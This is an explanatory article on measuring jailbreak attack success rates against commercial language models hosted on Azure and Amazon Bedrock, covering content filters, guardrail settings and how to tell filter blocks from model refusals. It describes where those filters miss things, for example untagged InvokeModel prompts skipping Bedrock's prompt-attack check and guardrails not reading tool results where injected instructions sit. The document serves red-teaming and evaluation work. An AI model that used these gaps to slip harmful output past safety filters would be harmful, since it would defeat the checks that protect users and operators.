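# Safety testing of commercial language models through Azure and Amazon Bedrock

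## Model weights, hosted interfaces and the parties involved

A large language model is a program that produces text piece by piece. What it has learned is stored in its weights (also called parameters), the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Researchers test a model's safety by sending it requests it should decline and recording its responses. For most leading commercial models, the developer (the company that trained the model) keeps the weights private, so outside researchers cannot test their own copy and buy access instead. Microsoft sells access through its Azure cloud, in a service it now calls Microsoft Foundry, and Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells it through Amazon Bedrock.

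A hosted model comes with account checks, filters on prompts and answers, and logs that someone may review. Four parties are involved. The developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trained the model. The platform, here Azure or Bedrock, sells access to it. The customer holds the cloud account and has accepted its terms. The tester writes the prompts and judges the answers. The customer and the tester are often the same person, but a doctoral student may use a university's Azure subscription, in which case a breach of the terms puts the university's account at risk.

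### What the tester holds

A model has open weights if anyone can download its parameters and run them. A tester who does so controls the parameters, the software that runs them, every setting of that software and what is recorded. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) describes such a test on models including Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The experimenters ran them with Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. They fixed the temperature (the amount of chance in the choice of each word) at 0.7 and capped answers at 512 tokens, or word fragments. They did not record which version of Ollama generated the answers, and they set no random seed, so a rerun may not reproduce the answers. Such a test does not pass through anyone else's filter. According to Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the Model Catalog*,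 a customer who downloads a model chooses where to run it and is responsible for data handling.

A cloud can also host an open-weight model, and how much the tester controls then depends on the product. With Azure's managed compute, the weights run on virtual machines that the customer rents and manages. Microsoft uses this route for models from the public repository Hugging Face and for some from Meta and Mistral, and a customer who wants filtering has to call a separate Microsoft service. Azure sells other Meta and Mistral models through a hosted API, which lets customers send requests to a model that someone else runs. Microsoft manages the machines, processes the prompts and applies text filters to language models by default. Two laboratories can therefore both report a test of "Mistral on Azure" when one tested a model without a filter and the other tested a model with one.

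The same ambiguity exists at Amazon. AWS re:Post's *Implementing DeepSeek AI model restrictions across your AWS organization* lists two ready-made routes to the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-R1, one of them through Bedrock. Its smaller "distilled" versions can also be imported into Bedrock or run on a rented machine. Whatever the route, a tester of an open-weight model can also download the weights and run the same prompts on their own hardware, which is impossible with a closed model. If the cloud runs the same version, comparing the results shows how much of the outcome came from the cloud.

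To test a closed model behind a hosted API, the tester has an account, a key and the name of a deployment. The tester sends text, along with any settings the interface accepts, and receives text or an error message. Without access to the weights, the tester cannot run attacks that compute on them. The developer and the operator decide what the interface accepts and returns. For example, according to Microsoft's guide of May 2026, Microsoft allowed only two values for the setting that controls how Claude Opus 4.7 reasons before it answers.

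### Who runs the computation

OpenAI's models on Azure are among those Microsoft sells directly. Microsoft hosts them in its own environment and states that they do not interact with any service OpenAI operates, such as ChatGPT or OpenAI's own API. OpenAI does not see the prompts or the answers. Any safeguards OpenAI runs on its own service are therefore absent on Azure unless Microsoft runs a copy of them.

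Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes two options for hosting its Claude models for Azure customers, and Anthropic operates both. One runs on Azure's infrastructure and covers some models of the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku lines. The other runs on Anthropic's own infrastructure and covers every Claude model in Foundry, so the Fable and Mythos models are available only through this option. Customers choose in a menu labelled "Model version", and the default is the Azure-hosted version when a model has both. The choice matters for testing agents because code execution and file handling work only in the Anthropic-hosted version.

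According to AWS's *Data protection*, Bedrock hosts each developer's models in a Model Deployment Account. Each developer has one such account per AWS Region, which the Bedrock team owns and operates. AWS copies the developer's software into the account. The developer cannot access the account, and therefore cannot see Bedrock's logs or customers' prompts and answers.

Claude Fable 5 was an exception when it arrived on Bedrock in June 2026, because AWS required customers to opt in to sharing their data with Anthropic before they could call it. AWS's *Data retention* now classes that setting as legacy. AWS does the human review that Anthropic requires for its Fable models, and shares no content with model developers. A tester's account of the June arrangement would therefore be out of date about who can read the content.

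AWS customers can also buy Claude Platform on AWS, which is easy to confuse with Claude in Bedrock. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* describes the platform as Anthropic's own service, with AWS handling sign-in and billing.

| Service | Who runs the model | Where | Do prompts reach the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models on Azure | Microsoft | Azure | No |
| Claude in Foundry, "Hosted on Azure" | Anthropic | Azure | Yes |
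| Claude in Foundry, "Hosted on Anthropic" | Anthropic | Anthropic's infrastructure | Yes |
| Claude in Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS | No |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | AWS infrastructure; workspaces created before 18 September 2026 may run elsewhere | Yes |

### Why researchers go through a cloud

Researchers need a hosted API to test models whose weights are closed. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell access directly, but one reason to go through Azure or Amazon instead is to reduce paperwork. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Microsoft Foundry* advertises that Claude works under a customer's existing Azure agreements, with no separate vendor approval. InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry*, a trade-press report of July 2026, likewise says the practical benefit is that customers can spend an already committed Azure budget without taking on a new supplier.

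Data rules can determine which platform an organisation uses before it considers research design. Anthropic directs organisations to Bedrock if they need AWS to be the only company that processes their data, or if they must meet certain US government or health-data standards. InfoQ quoted a practitioner whose client, a large Dutch bank, does not allow Anthropic's models through Foundry because Foundry had no European data zone for Claude. Another practitioner found OpenAI's models on Azure much easier to get approved because Microsoft runs them.

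The platforms also offer many models in one place, which is convenient for a study that compares developers. Microsoft counts more than 1,900 models in its catalogue. The customer gets one account and one bill, but not a fully uniform interface, because Claude in Foundry keeps Anthropic's own request format.

Nearly all of this testimony comes from sellers and companies. Applying it to university laboratories is an inference, but a reasonable one, because universities also have procurement offices and data-protection rules.

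### The path of one request

When a university tester sends a prompt to an OpenAI model on Azure, Azure first checks the key or identity token sent with it. The university controls who holds those credentials, and Microsoft controls which subscriptions qualify and how many requests they may send. In May 2026, while Claude on Azure was still in preview, Microsoft admitted only enterprise subscriptions to it and excluded student, free-trial and credit-only accounts, the kinds a small academic group tends to have. Microsoft has since made the service generally available and may have relaxed these restrictions.

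As part of the account check on Bedrock, AWS tries to enable a model automatically at the first call. This works only if the user has the right marketplace permissions. Otherwise, a colleague who has them must enable the model once. For the Fable models, AWS also rejects the request unless the customer has agreed to retention and human review.

A platform filter is a classifier, run by the cloud service, that checks prompts or answers and can block them. Microsoft runs one in real time for the OpenAI model, and customers can configure its thresholds within limits. Amazon calls Bedrock's version a guardrail. In May 2026, Microsoft supplied no built-in content filter for Claude in Foundry and told customers to arrange their own, though Anthropic runs developer classifiers that can stop a request before or during the answer.

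If the prompt passes the input filter, it reaches the model, which runs on Microsoft's machines. OpenAI's training determines how the model tends to respond, and the customer supplies the system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation). The model may decline to answer, and only this counts as a refusal. Its response then goes through the output filter, which is controlled the same way as the input filter, and the tester receives whatever the filter lets through.

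The last step is logging, and the customer and the provider may each keep a log. For Claude in Foundry, Anthropic recommends that the customer keep at least 30 days of logs. The provider may also review traffic for breaches of its rules, which is called abuse monitoring. For the OpenAI model on Azure, Microsoft uses algorithms to look for signs of misuse and may select a sample of prompts and answers for review, usually by AI models and, where necessary, by authorised employees. For Claude in Foundry, Anthropic reviews the content that its safety systems flag. On Bedrock, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes automated classifiers that run on both inputs and outputs. AWS may share metrics from these classifiers with the model's developer, but not the text itself.

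When a tester gets no help, the cause is a rejected account, a blocked prompt, a refusal by the model or a blocked answer. Only the refusal is direct evidence of how the model behaves.

### Jailbreaks, success rates and two kinds of test

A jailbreak is an input that gets a system to give help its safeguards exist to withhold. The usual measure of how well jailbreaks work is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks that a judge counts as successful. The judge may be a person, a keyword search or another language model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the target as a system L with a configuration φ, which includes the system prompt and the temperature. An attack turns a harmful request P into an altered prompt P′, and the judge J returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. For n attacks, then:

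ASR = (1/n) · Σ J(L(P′ᵢ; φ), Pᵢ)

Each symbol stands for a choice that can change the attack success rate (ASR), and the choice of judge alone can change it greatly. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tried eight attacks on three open-weight models and scored the answers in three ways. One family of attacks had a mean ASR of 96.0% under keyword matching and 2.7% when a language model judged the answers under more careful instructions. The ASR also depends on the unit of counting. Some studies divide by attempts, and others divide by harmful requests and count a request as a success if any attempt at it gets through. If a tester tries 100 requests five times each and succeeds 50 times, spread over 30 of the requests, the ASR is 10% by attempts and 30% by requests.

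In hosted testing, what L refers to depends on the type of test. L is the model without any outside filter in a model-level test, and everything between the customer's prompt and the output the customer sees in a system-level test.

In an invented case, a tester asks for a phishing e-mail that imitates a particular bank and words the request in 100 ways. With no filter present, the model writes a usable e-mail 40 times. Through the service, the input filter stops 25 of those 40 prompts, the output filter stops 13 of the 15 remaining answers, and the customer receives two e-mails. The model-level ASR is 40%, so the model can be made to help without much trouble, but the system-level ASR is 2%, so a customer of this service can seldom get that help. A bank worried about criminals with ordinary cloud accounts needs the system-level figure, while anyone worried that the weights will leak, or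 that another seller will offer the same model with weaker filters, needs the model-level figure. A tester who has only the hosted service sees the two e-mails but cannot work out the model-level figure from them, because the prompts that the input filter stopped never reached the model.

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured such a gap in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*. They write the service as Filter(LLM(Filter(P))) and count a jailbreak as successful only if the prompt passes the first filter, the answer passes the second, and the judge still finds the result harmful. On a set of 417 harmful prompts, one automated attack had an attack success rate of 98% against Mistral-7B with no filter. With filters added, an average of 22% of its attempts passed both the input and output checks undetected, ranging from 0% with one of the six filters to 57% with another.

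Xin and colleagues conclude that at least one filter could detect nearly every technique they tried, and that earlier studies of models alone may have overstated the practical danger. The first conclusion is less reassuring than it sounds, because a customer's prompt passes only through the filters that the platform, the developer and the customer have set up, and these may not include whichever of the six filters works best against a given technique.

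## Microsoft's content filters on Azure

By default, Azure applies a guardrail named Microsoft.DefaultV2 to the OpenAI models that customers deploy. Microsoft defines a guardrail as a named collection of controls. Each control specifies a risk to look for, where Azure looks for it and what Azure does when it finds it. For a plain model, Azure can check the user's prompt and the model's answer.

The default guardrail has classifiers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. They rate the severity of each prompt and answer, and block any rated medium or higher. The guardrail also includes a detector for user prompt attacks, Microsoft's term for prompts meant to make the model break its training or its system prompt. This detector checks only prompts and returns a yes or no instead of a severity level. Two similar checks look for protected material in answers, one for known text such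 as song lyrics and the other for code that matches public repositories. These two checks matter little for most safety tests, but they would affect a study of copyright.

Other detectors are off by default. In December 2025, Microsoft's *Configure content filters* listed the detector for indirect attacks among them. An indirect attack is an instruction that a third party has hidden in a document the model reads. A study of these attacks on a default deployment therefore tests the model without the detector Microsoft built to catch them.

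According to Microsoft, Azure runs the harm classifiers and the prompt-attack detector on the latest user message in a chat. The labels returned with each turn describe that message, not the whole conversation, so a tester running long conversations needs to log them at every turn.

### Severity levels and thresholds

The classifiers sort text into four levels: safe, low, medium and high. Microsoft defines each level separately for each kind of harm. In the violence category, safe text may mention violence in a news, medical or historical setting, and the technical specifications of sporting guns also count as safe. Low covers mild violence in fiction and personal accounts. Medium covers graphic depictions, threats, and requests or instructions for a violent act. High covers terrorist propaganda and the planning of attacks on people. For self-harm, advice on how to injure oneself is medium,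 and instructions that lead to death are high.

Azure's severity labels are a poor substitute for a judge's verdict in a jailbreak test. The labels measure how severe a text is, whereas the judge usually grades whether the answer gives the requested help. For example, a bully's threat and instructions for hurting someone can both be labeled medium, although only the instructions would help an attacker.

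Microsoft trained and tested the four harm classifiers in eight languages: English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese. It warns that accuracy may vary in other languages, so a result in English cannot be assumed to hold in Swahili, for example.

The threshold is the lowest severity that Azure blocks, so Low is stricter than High. In its overview of guardrails, Microsoft labels Low "least restrictive" and High "most restrictive", but the descriptions next to those labels show that Low flags everything from low severity up and High flags only the most severe content. *Configure content filters* correctly describes the setting that blocks low, medium and high content as the strictest. A tester who picked High to test the tightest filter would get the loosest one that customers can choose without approval, so papers should state what the setting blocks.

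| Setting for the four harms | Azure blocks | Azure lets through | Needs Microsoft's approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low, medium and high severity | Safe | No |
| Medium (default) | Medium and high | Safe and low | No |
| High | High | Safe, low and medium | No |
| Annotate only | Nothing | Everything, with labels | Yes |
| Off | Nothing | Everything | Yes |

### What the tester sees

Testers can distinguish a block by Azure from a refusal by the model if they record more than the response text. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes the signals that separate the two. Each answer includes a finish reason, a short code for why the text ended.

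| What happened | HTTP status | Finish reason | Text the tester receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure blocked the prompt | 400, with error code content_filter | None | None |
| Azure blocked the answer | 200 | content_filter | Usually none; with streaming, whatever arrived before the block |
| The model refused | 200 | stop | The refusal |
| The filter did not run | 200 | stop or length | The whole answer, with the error content_filter_error |

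A blocked prompt is easy to mistake for a blocked response. In Microsoft's sample error, the message reads "The response was filtered" even though Azure blocked the prompt and the model generated no response. The status code and the field that names the prompt are more reliable than the message.

When the interface streams an answer, sending it piece by piece, Azure can cut the answer off after the tester has received the first part. Studies with different rules for whether such a fragment counts as a successful attack will get different attack success rates from the same responses.

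The case in the last row of the table is worth checking for in every analysis. If the filtering system is down or too slow, Azure completes the request anyway and reports the error alongside the answer. A harmful answer that arrives this way is evidence about the model, but a tester who overlooks the error would wrongly conclude that the attack also got past a working filter.

Microsoft's training exercise *Apply content filters to prevent the output of harmful content* has learners compare a filter blocking a request with a model refusing one. They ask a model to help plan a getaway from a bank robbery, and the default filter may return an error. They then ask for an offensive joke about Scotsmen, which the filter may allow but the model may decline to tell.

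### Annotating, blocking and approval

Besides the error signals, Azure can return annotations, labels that show what each classifier found. Annotations for the four harms show the severity level and whether Azure filtered the text. Those for the prompt-attack detector show whether Azure detected an attack and whether it filtered the prompt. Prompts and answers have separate annotations. A control can either annotate and block text, or annotate it and let it through.

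Any customer can set the harm thresholds to Low, Medium or High, separately for prompts and answers. Any customer can also switch off the prompt-attack detector and the protected-material checks, or set them to annotate without blocking. A customer needs approval to do either with the four harm classifiers. In the newer portal, customers without approval can give these four controls a different threshold but cannot delete them.

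As of June 2026, Microsoft limited that approval to customers and partners who had a Microsoft account team or belonged to an eligible programme, and who met further requirements. In December 2025 it had offered approval only to "managed customers" and said it was not possible to become one. An academic group with an ordinary subscription will therefore probably have to keep the harm classifiers on. With them on, it cannot run a clean model-level test of an OpenAI model on Azure. The university may restrict the group's settings further, because Microsoft lets an organisation require minimum guardrail controls across a whole subscription.

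Azure annotates text whether or not it blocks it, so one run at the loosest permitted setting also shows what the default would have blocked. Suppose a tester sends 200 harmful requests with the harm thresholds at High and the prompt-attack detector on annotate only, and receives 30 usable answers. Azure rated the prompt or the answer medium severity in 18 of these cases and detected a prompt attack in 4 others. The default guardrail would have blocked those 22 and let 8 through, so the attack success rate is 15% at the loose setting and 4% at the default. The model's own rate in this run is at least 15%, because Azure may have blocked, as high severity, other usable answers or requests that the model would have answered.

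A tester can also override a deployment's guardrail for a single request by naming another guardrail in a header. The same prompt can then be sent to the same deployment under two guardrails, which is a cleaner comparison than using two deployments. The override does not work for chats that include images, for which Azure uses the default guardrail.

Azure has looser filtering rules for some models in its catalogue. Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)*, which covers the older portal, describes serverless deployments, where Microsoft runs a catalogue model and the customer rents no machine. The default filter for text models in these deployments also blocks content of medium severity or higher, but the customer can turn it off for an individual endpoint with a toggle, and Microsoft doesn't mention any need for approval. The filter applies only through the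 Model Inference API, so customers who use another interface get no filtering unless they add it.

### Harms outside the four categories

Jailbreak tests cover more subjects than the four harm classifiers. In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) tested commercial filters on jailbreak prompts and wrote a list of ten categories for language models acting as moderators. Six of the ten categories match Azure's default filters.

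| Category in the list of Kuamr and colleagues | Closest harm category in Azure's default |
|---|---|
| Violent crimes | Violence |
| Sex crimes | Sexual |
| Child exploitation | Sexual |
| Sexual content | Sexual |
| Self-harm | Self-harm |
| Hate | Hate and fairness |
| Chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons | Violence, in part |
| Non-violent crimes, including fraud, hacking and malware | None |
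| Controlled substances | None |
| Defamation | None |

Some test sets divide harm much more finely. *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one called AIR-Bench, which has about 6,000 prompts in 314 risk categories drawn from regulations and company policies.

Azure's content filters have no separate category for chemical and biological weapons, but parts of the violence category cover them. Its description includes weapons in general, and its medium level includes instructions for violent acts that could cause mass harm. A request that announces a plan to poison people fits that definition. Microsoft's definitions don't specify how the classifier rates a purely technical request, so a tester would have to measure it.

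None of the four descriptions mentions malicious code. The check on protected code looks for matches with public repositories, not for harmful code. The prompt-attack detector can stop a malware request only if the prompt also tries to make the model break its rules. A customer can add a blocklist of terms, but this could also block security staff who discuss malware as part of their work. Beyond these, the only protection during the request is the model's own refusal, though abuse monitoring may also pick up the traffic.

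When a plain request for malware gets no help on Azure, the most likely reason is that the model refused, so the system-level test comes close to a model-level one. If the request is for graphic violence, the filter may well be the reason. A study that pools the two into one attack success rate therefore mixes a measure of mostly OpenAI's training with one that partly reflects Microsoft's classifiers. The filter categories also have looser boundaries than their names suggest. Microsoft expects that the filter may block the bank robbery getaway plan in its training exercise, even though such a plan need not involve violence.

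### Agents have their own guardrail

An agent is a model that can act through tools, such as web search or database queries. Azure can scan an agent at two extra points, the call to a tool and the tool's response. Both scans were still in preview in June 2026. An agent inherits its underlying model's guardrail, which may be a custom one, unless the customer assigns a guardrail to the agent. The agent's guardrail then completely replaces the model's. The system covers only agents that customers build in Microsoft's Foundry Agent Service.

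Microsoft illustrates the rule with a model whose violence threshold is High and an agent, built on that model, whose threshold is Low. The agent has no violence control on its tools. When a user calls the model's deployment directly, Azure blocks only high-severity violence. When a user goes through the agent, Azure blocks violence of low severity or higher in the user's input and the final answer, but does not scan for it in anything that passes between the agent and its tools.

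A test of "GPT-4o mini on Azure" can therefore give different results with the same deployment, depending on whether the tester called the model or the agent. Agents also cannot use the annotate-only action, so a tester who wants to see what the filter would have caught, without letting it block anything, has to call the model directly.

### Whether the filters cover Claude

Microsoft's guardrail system applies to models "sold by Azure". Claude is not one of them, because Anthropic offers it through the Azure Marketplace. This is consistent with Microsoft's May 2026 statement that Foundry has no built-in filter for Claude.

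However, in its documentation for the older portal, Microsoft claimed, also in May 2026, that Foundry applies default safety to all models except audio models. The statement about Claude is the better guide because it is more specific and agrees with the June 2026 description of the guardrail system. Some doubt remains because that statement predates Claude's general release in Foundry. Virtualization Review's *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026) reports that Microsoft made Claude generally available there on 29 June and promised "Azure-native controls", which could mean filters, or only sign-in and billing. In its guide to Claude in Foundry, Anthropic mentions its own safety systems but no Microsoft filter.

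A Claude request on Azure probably passes through no Microsoft filter unless the customer has added one. If so, a paper that compares an OpenAI model with Claude on Azure, both with default settings, compares a model behind Microsoft's classifiers with one behind Anthropic's. A difference in attack success rate could come from the models or from the classifiers. Testers can make the comparison fairer by also running Claude's prompts and answers through Azure AI Content Safety, the service that supplies the guardrails' classifiers.

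### Measured misses and false alarms

A filter can let harmful text through (a miss) or block harmless text (a false alarm). Two company studies from April 2025 measured both kinds of error for Azure, one by Giskard AI and the other by Enkrypt AI, which sells a competing guardrail.

Le Jeune and colleagues at Giskard reviewed more than 700 incidents and collected 68 real conversations in which a chatbot had caused trouble for the organisation running it. They wrote a harmless version of each by correcting the chatbot's replies. Azure's harm classifiers and its prompt-attack detector together flagged 33 of the 68 bad conversations (49%) and 1 of the 68 corrected ones (1.5%). The 2.94% that the paper gives as Azure's false positive rate is the share of Azure's 34 flags that were wrong. OpenAI's moderation service flagged 8 of the bad conversations and none of the corrected ones. GPT-4o, given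 instructions that described the study's own categories, flagged 61 of the bad conversations and 5 of the corrected ones.

The 49% detection rate is a harsh measure of Azure, because more than a third of the incidents that Giskard reviewed involved false or invented information, which none of the four harm categories covers. Only 15% involved deliberate abuse, so the rate is also weak evidence of how well Azure catches jailbreaks. The 1.5% false-alarm rate does not measure how often Azure blocks harmless prompts, because the researchers checked only the chatbot's messages in the corrected conversations. With 68 conversations, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 37% to 60% by chance alone, and Le Jeune and colleagues warn against using the collection as a quantitative benchmark.

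Kuamr and colleagues at Enkrypt used prompts built for the purpose, five sets of attacks and five mostly of harmless requests. They scored each filter with F1, which combines precision P (the share of flags that were right) and recall R (the share of harmful items the filter flagged):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The F1 scores are averages over the harmful and harmless classes, weighted by class size. Azure scored between 0.81 and 1.00 on the harmless sets, so it raised few false alarms on most of them. On the attack sets, it scored 0.82 on prompt injections, 0.77 on very long prompts, and 0.16, 0.08 and 0.01 on the other three. If a set contains only harmful prompts, every flag is correct, so precision is 1 and recall is F1 / (2 − F1). Under that assumption, Azure flagged about one prompt in 200 in the set where it scored 0.01.

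Such a low score on SAGE calls for caution, because several of the same researchers helped create the set and their company's product scored 0.90 on it. They also do not specify which of Azure's detectors they ran or at what threshold. If they ran only the prompt-attack detector, a near-zero score on direct harmful requests would be unsurprising, since that detector does not look for harmful subjects. That would also fit the good score on prompt injections, but not the 0.08 on a set of proven jailbreaks, which the detector is supposed to catch.

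Both studies found few false alarms and many misses. This suggests that the requests Azure blocks are usually harmful, but that a request that passes may be one the filter missed. Neither study measured Microsoft.DefaultV2 in front of a deployed model, and Microsoft may have changed the classifiers since. A research group can get a current figure from its own deployment by sending prompts it already knows to be harmful or harmless, half of each, and counting the annotations.

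## Amazon's guardrails on Bedrock

A model on Amazon Bedrock runs without a general content filter unless the customer adds one. Amazon packages its filters as a guardrail, which the customer creates and configures. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* explains that customers use a guardrail with a model by referring to it in the call. Each request must include the guardrail's ID and version. A test script can therefore run on Bedrock without Amazon's content filters ever checking its requests, whereas Microsoft's filters normally check every request from a script that calls an OpenAI model on Azure with default settings.

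When a request names a guardrail, Bedrock checks the prompt against all the guardrail's policies in parallel. If a check finds a violation, Bedrock discards the model's work and returns a message the customer wrote in advance. Otherwise, Bedrock checks the model's answer too, and passes it on unchanged, masks parts of it, or replaces it with a prepared message.

### What a guardrail can contain

AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists six kinds of safeguard, and a guardrail may contain as few as one. Readers therefore learn very little from a paper that reports results "with Bedrock Guardrails on", because the guardrail might have contained nothing but a list of banned words.

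Of Bedrock's guardrails, the content filters matter most for jailbreak tests. They cover hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and prompt attacks. Azure's default filter has no category for insults or misconduct, and Bedrock has none specifically for self-harm. Judging by its name, the misconduct filter should catch some of the fraud and hacking requests that fall outside Azure's four harm categories, but a tester would have to measure how many.

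The customer sets a strength for each category. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* defines the strengths by how confident the classifier is that a text is harmful.

| Filter strength | Bedrock blocks text rated harmful with | Bedrock lets through |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Everything |
| Low | High confidence | Medium, low and no confidence |
| Medium | High or medium confidence | Low and no confidence |
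| High | High, medium or low confidence | No confidence |

The strictest filter setting is High on Bedrock but Low on Azure. Azure filters text by how severe it is, while Bedrock filters it by how likely it is to belong to a harmful category. A mild but unmistakably sexual joke could therefore be blocked at Bedrock's Low setting and still pass Azure's default filter.

Denied topics are subjects that the customer describes in a sentence or two, with optional sample phrases. In AWS's example, a guardrail denies heavy metal music and answers a request for a heavy metal playlist with a prewritten apology. A laboratory could deny malware in the same way, but its results would then describe a filter it had written itself. Word filters block exact words and phrases, and AWS supplies a list for profanity. Sensitive-information filters block or mask personal data, such as social security numbers,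 and any pattern the customer defines. The remaining safeguards check whether an answer agrees with a source document or a set of logical rules, so they seldom matter in a jailbreak test.

Content filters and denied topics come in two tiers. According to AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies*, the Classic tier supports English, French and Spanish. The Standard tier supports many more languages, detects prompt attacks more reliably, and can find harmful content hidden in code, for instance in comments or variable names. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Tailor responsible AI with new safeguard tiers in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), a repost of Amazon's blog, states that Classic was the default when AWS introduced the tiers. A study that kept the Classic tier while testing jailbreaks in Swahili or in program code would have tested a filter that Amazon does not offer for that purpose.

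### Which parts of a request the guardrail reads

The text a guardrail checks depends on how the tester calls the model. Bedrock's Converse call takes a conversation as a list of messages, with a separate system prompt, while InvokeModel takes a request in the model's own format. With either call, the customer can mark passages for the guardrail to check.

| Call | If the tester marks nothing | If the tester marks some text |
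|---|---|---|
| Converse | The guardrail reads all messages but not the system prompt | It reads only the marked text |
| InvokeModel | It reads the whole prompt, but the prompt-attack filter does not work | It reads only the marked text, and the prompt-attack filter works |

The most serious mistake a jailbreak tester can make on Bedrock is to send InvokeModel requests without tags around the user's text. AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* warns that these requests get no prompt-attack filtering. The prompt-attack filter looks for jailbreaks, for users' attempts to override the developer's instructions and, in the Standard tier, for attempts to extract the system prompt. Such attempts can look just like a developer's legitimate instructions, so the filter relies on tags to identify the user's text. A tester who sends 500 untagged jailbreaks through a guardrail set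 to maximum strength will record no prompt-attack detections, and may publish that Amazon's detector missed all 500 when it never examined them. AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content* confirms that the other filters read an untagged prompt in full, so the guardrail will still block some of the 500 and seem to be working normally.

In Converse, once a tester marks any passage in the messages, the guardrail skips the unmarked ones, so the main risk is marking too little. AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API* says in one place that the guardrail skips all unmarked text, but in another that word filters still check it. A tester who relies on a word filter can find out which is true by putting a listed word in unmarked text.

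If a tester doesn't mark any content for the guardrail to check, Converse applies it to earlier turns as well as the latest one, whereas Azure's harm classifiers run on the latest user message. On Bedrock, text from the second turn could therefore trigger a block at the fifth. A tester can avoid this by marking only the newest message.

An attached guardrail does not check the model's reasoning, tool definitions, the arguments the model passes to tools, or the tool results returned by the application, so it misses hidden instructions in a web page that an agent fetches and the application returns as a tool result. A test of indirect attacks with a guardrail attached therefore mostly measures the model's own resistance, unless the customer checks tool results in a separate call.

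### The signals a tester receives

When a Bedrock guardrail blocks a prompt, the Converse API returns a normally formatted response with the customer's prepared message in place of the model's answer, whereas Azure returns an error. In AWS's example the message reads "Sorry, I can't answer questions about heavy metal music", which a keyword search or a language-model judge would mistake for the model's own refusal. Only the stop reason, Bedrock's counterpart to Azure's finish reason, shows that the guardrail stepped in. Testers who write their own messages can prevent this confusion by using text that no model would produce, with one version for blocked prompts and another for blocked answers.

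| What happened | Signal | Text the tester receives |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail blocked the prompt | Stop reason guardrail_intervened, with an input assessment in the trace | The customer's message for blocked prompts |
| Guardrail blocked the answer | The same stop reason, with an output assessment | The customer's message for blocked answers |
| Guardrail masked personal data | The same stop reason, with the action ANONYMIZED in the trace | The answer, with placeholders such as {NAME} |
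| The model refused | An ordinary stop reason | The refusal |
| Bedrock detected apparent child sexual abuse material in an image | Possibly HTTP 400 with a ValidationException | None |

Testers should always turn on the trace, an optional record of what the guardrail found, because without it they cannot tell a masked answer from a blocked one. For example, if a model writes a full phishing email and the guardrail masks only the victim's name, a script that treats every `guardrail_intervened` as a block would count a successful attack as a failure. The trace also contains the answer before masking, so testers can judge what the model wrote. They should store the trace carefully because it includes the personal data.

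For each content filter, the trace can show the category, the confidence, the filter's strength and the action taken. It also shows how many characters the guardrail checked. In AWS's example, the guardrail checked 39 of 72 characters because the tester had marked only one of the two sentences. If a test is meant to cover the whole prompt and the count is lower than the prompt's length, the marking is wrong.

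When streaming a response, customers can have Bedrock either check each piece before releasing it or send the text while the check runs in the background. With background checking, harmful text can reach the tester before the guardrail acts, so the attack success rate depends partly on this setting.

### What Amazon applies to everyone

Some checks run whether or not the customer has a guardrail. Bedrock's automated abuse detection looks for apparent child sexual abuse material in images that customers send or models produce. If it finds any, AWS may block the request with the error in the table above, review the image and report it to the authorities. Other faulty requests can also return a 400 error, so the code alone does not show that this check blocked the request. A text-only test should not trigger the image check.

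Amazon's other measures for all customers are mainly monitoring, which does not change the answer as a content filter would. A tester without a guardrail can still receive something that looks like a block. AWS's *This content has been blocked by our content filters on Amazon Bedrock* is for customers who have received that message or had a model refuse a task in some other way. It attributes these outcomes to the model developers' safety training and usage policies and to Bedrock's own abuse detection, without linking the message to any one of them. A developer classifier could also be the cause. When no guardrail is attached, the tester should save the exact message and stop reason, and should not assign a cause without evidence.

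### One request under three set-ups

In a hypothetical case, a university tester uses the Converse API to ask a model on Bedrock to write a letter that will frighten a neighbour into moving away. The model, settings and wording stay the same throughout.

With no guardrail attached, the model writes the letter, and the response has a normal stop reason and no guardrail assessment. The tester records that the model complied and that no Amazon content filter was applied.

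The tester then names a guardrail in the request and turns on the trace. The guardrail uses the console's default settings. *AWS > Bedrock > Guardrail > Settings*, a page from the cloud-management software company Turbot, lists these as Medium for the five harm categories and High for prompt attacks. The violence filter rates the request harmful with medium confidence, and the tester receives "Sorry, I can't help with that." The trace's input assessment lists the violence filter, and the response shows zero tokens used. The tester records a blocked prompt and the guardrail's ID, version, tier and filter strengths.

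For the last run, the tester repeats the first request, with no guardrail named, from an account in the university's AWS organisation. The university enforces a guardrail centrally, so the tester receives the same polite sentence. Anyone who saved only the text would conclude that the model had complied the first time and refused the second. A field in the assessment, defined in AWS's *AppliedGuardrailDetails*, shows whether the guardrail came from the request, the account or the organisation. Here its value is ORGANIZATION_ENFORCED. The tester again records a blocked prompt, and should note that the filter's settings are the university's.

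Central enforcement became generally available in April 2026, so a filter may now apply to the same script that a laboratory ran unfiltered from its university's account in 2025. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management* describes how an administrator can include or exclude particular models, so two models in one study may get different treatment. The administrator also decides whether to respect callers' marks or scan everything.

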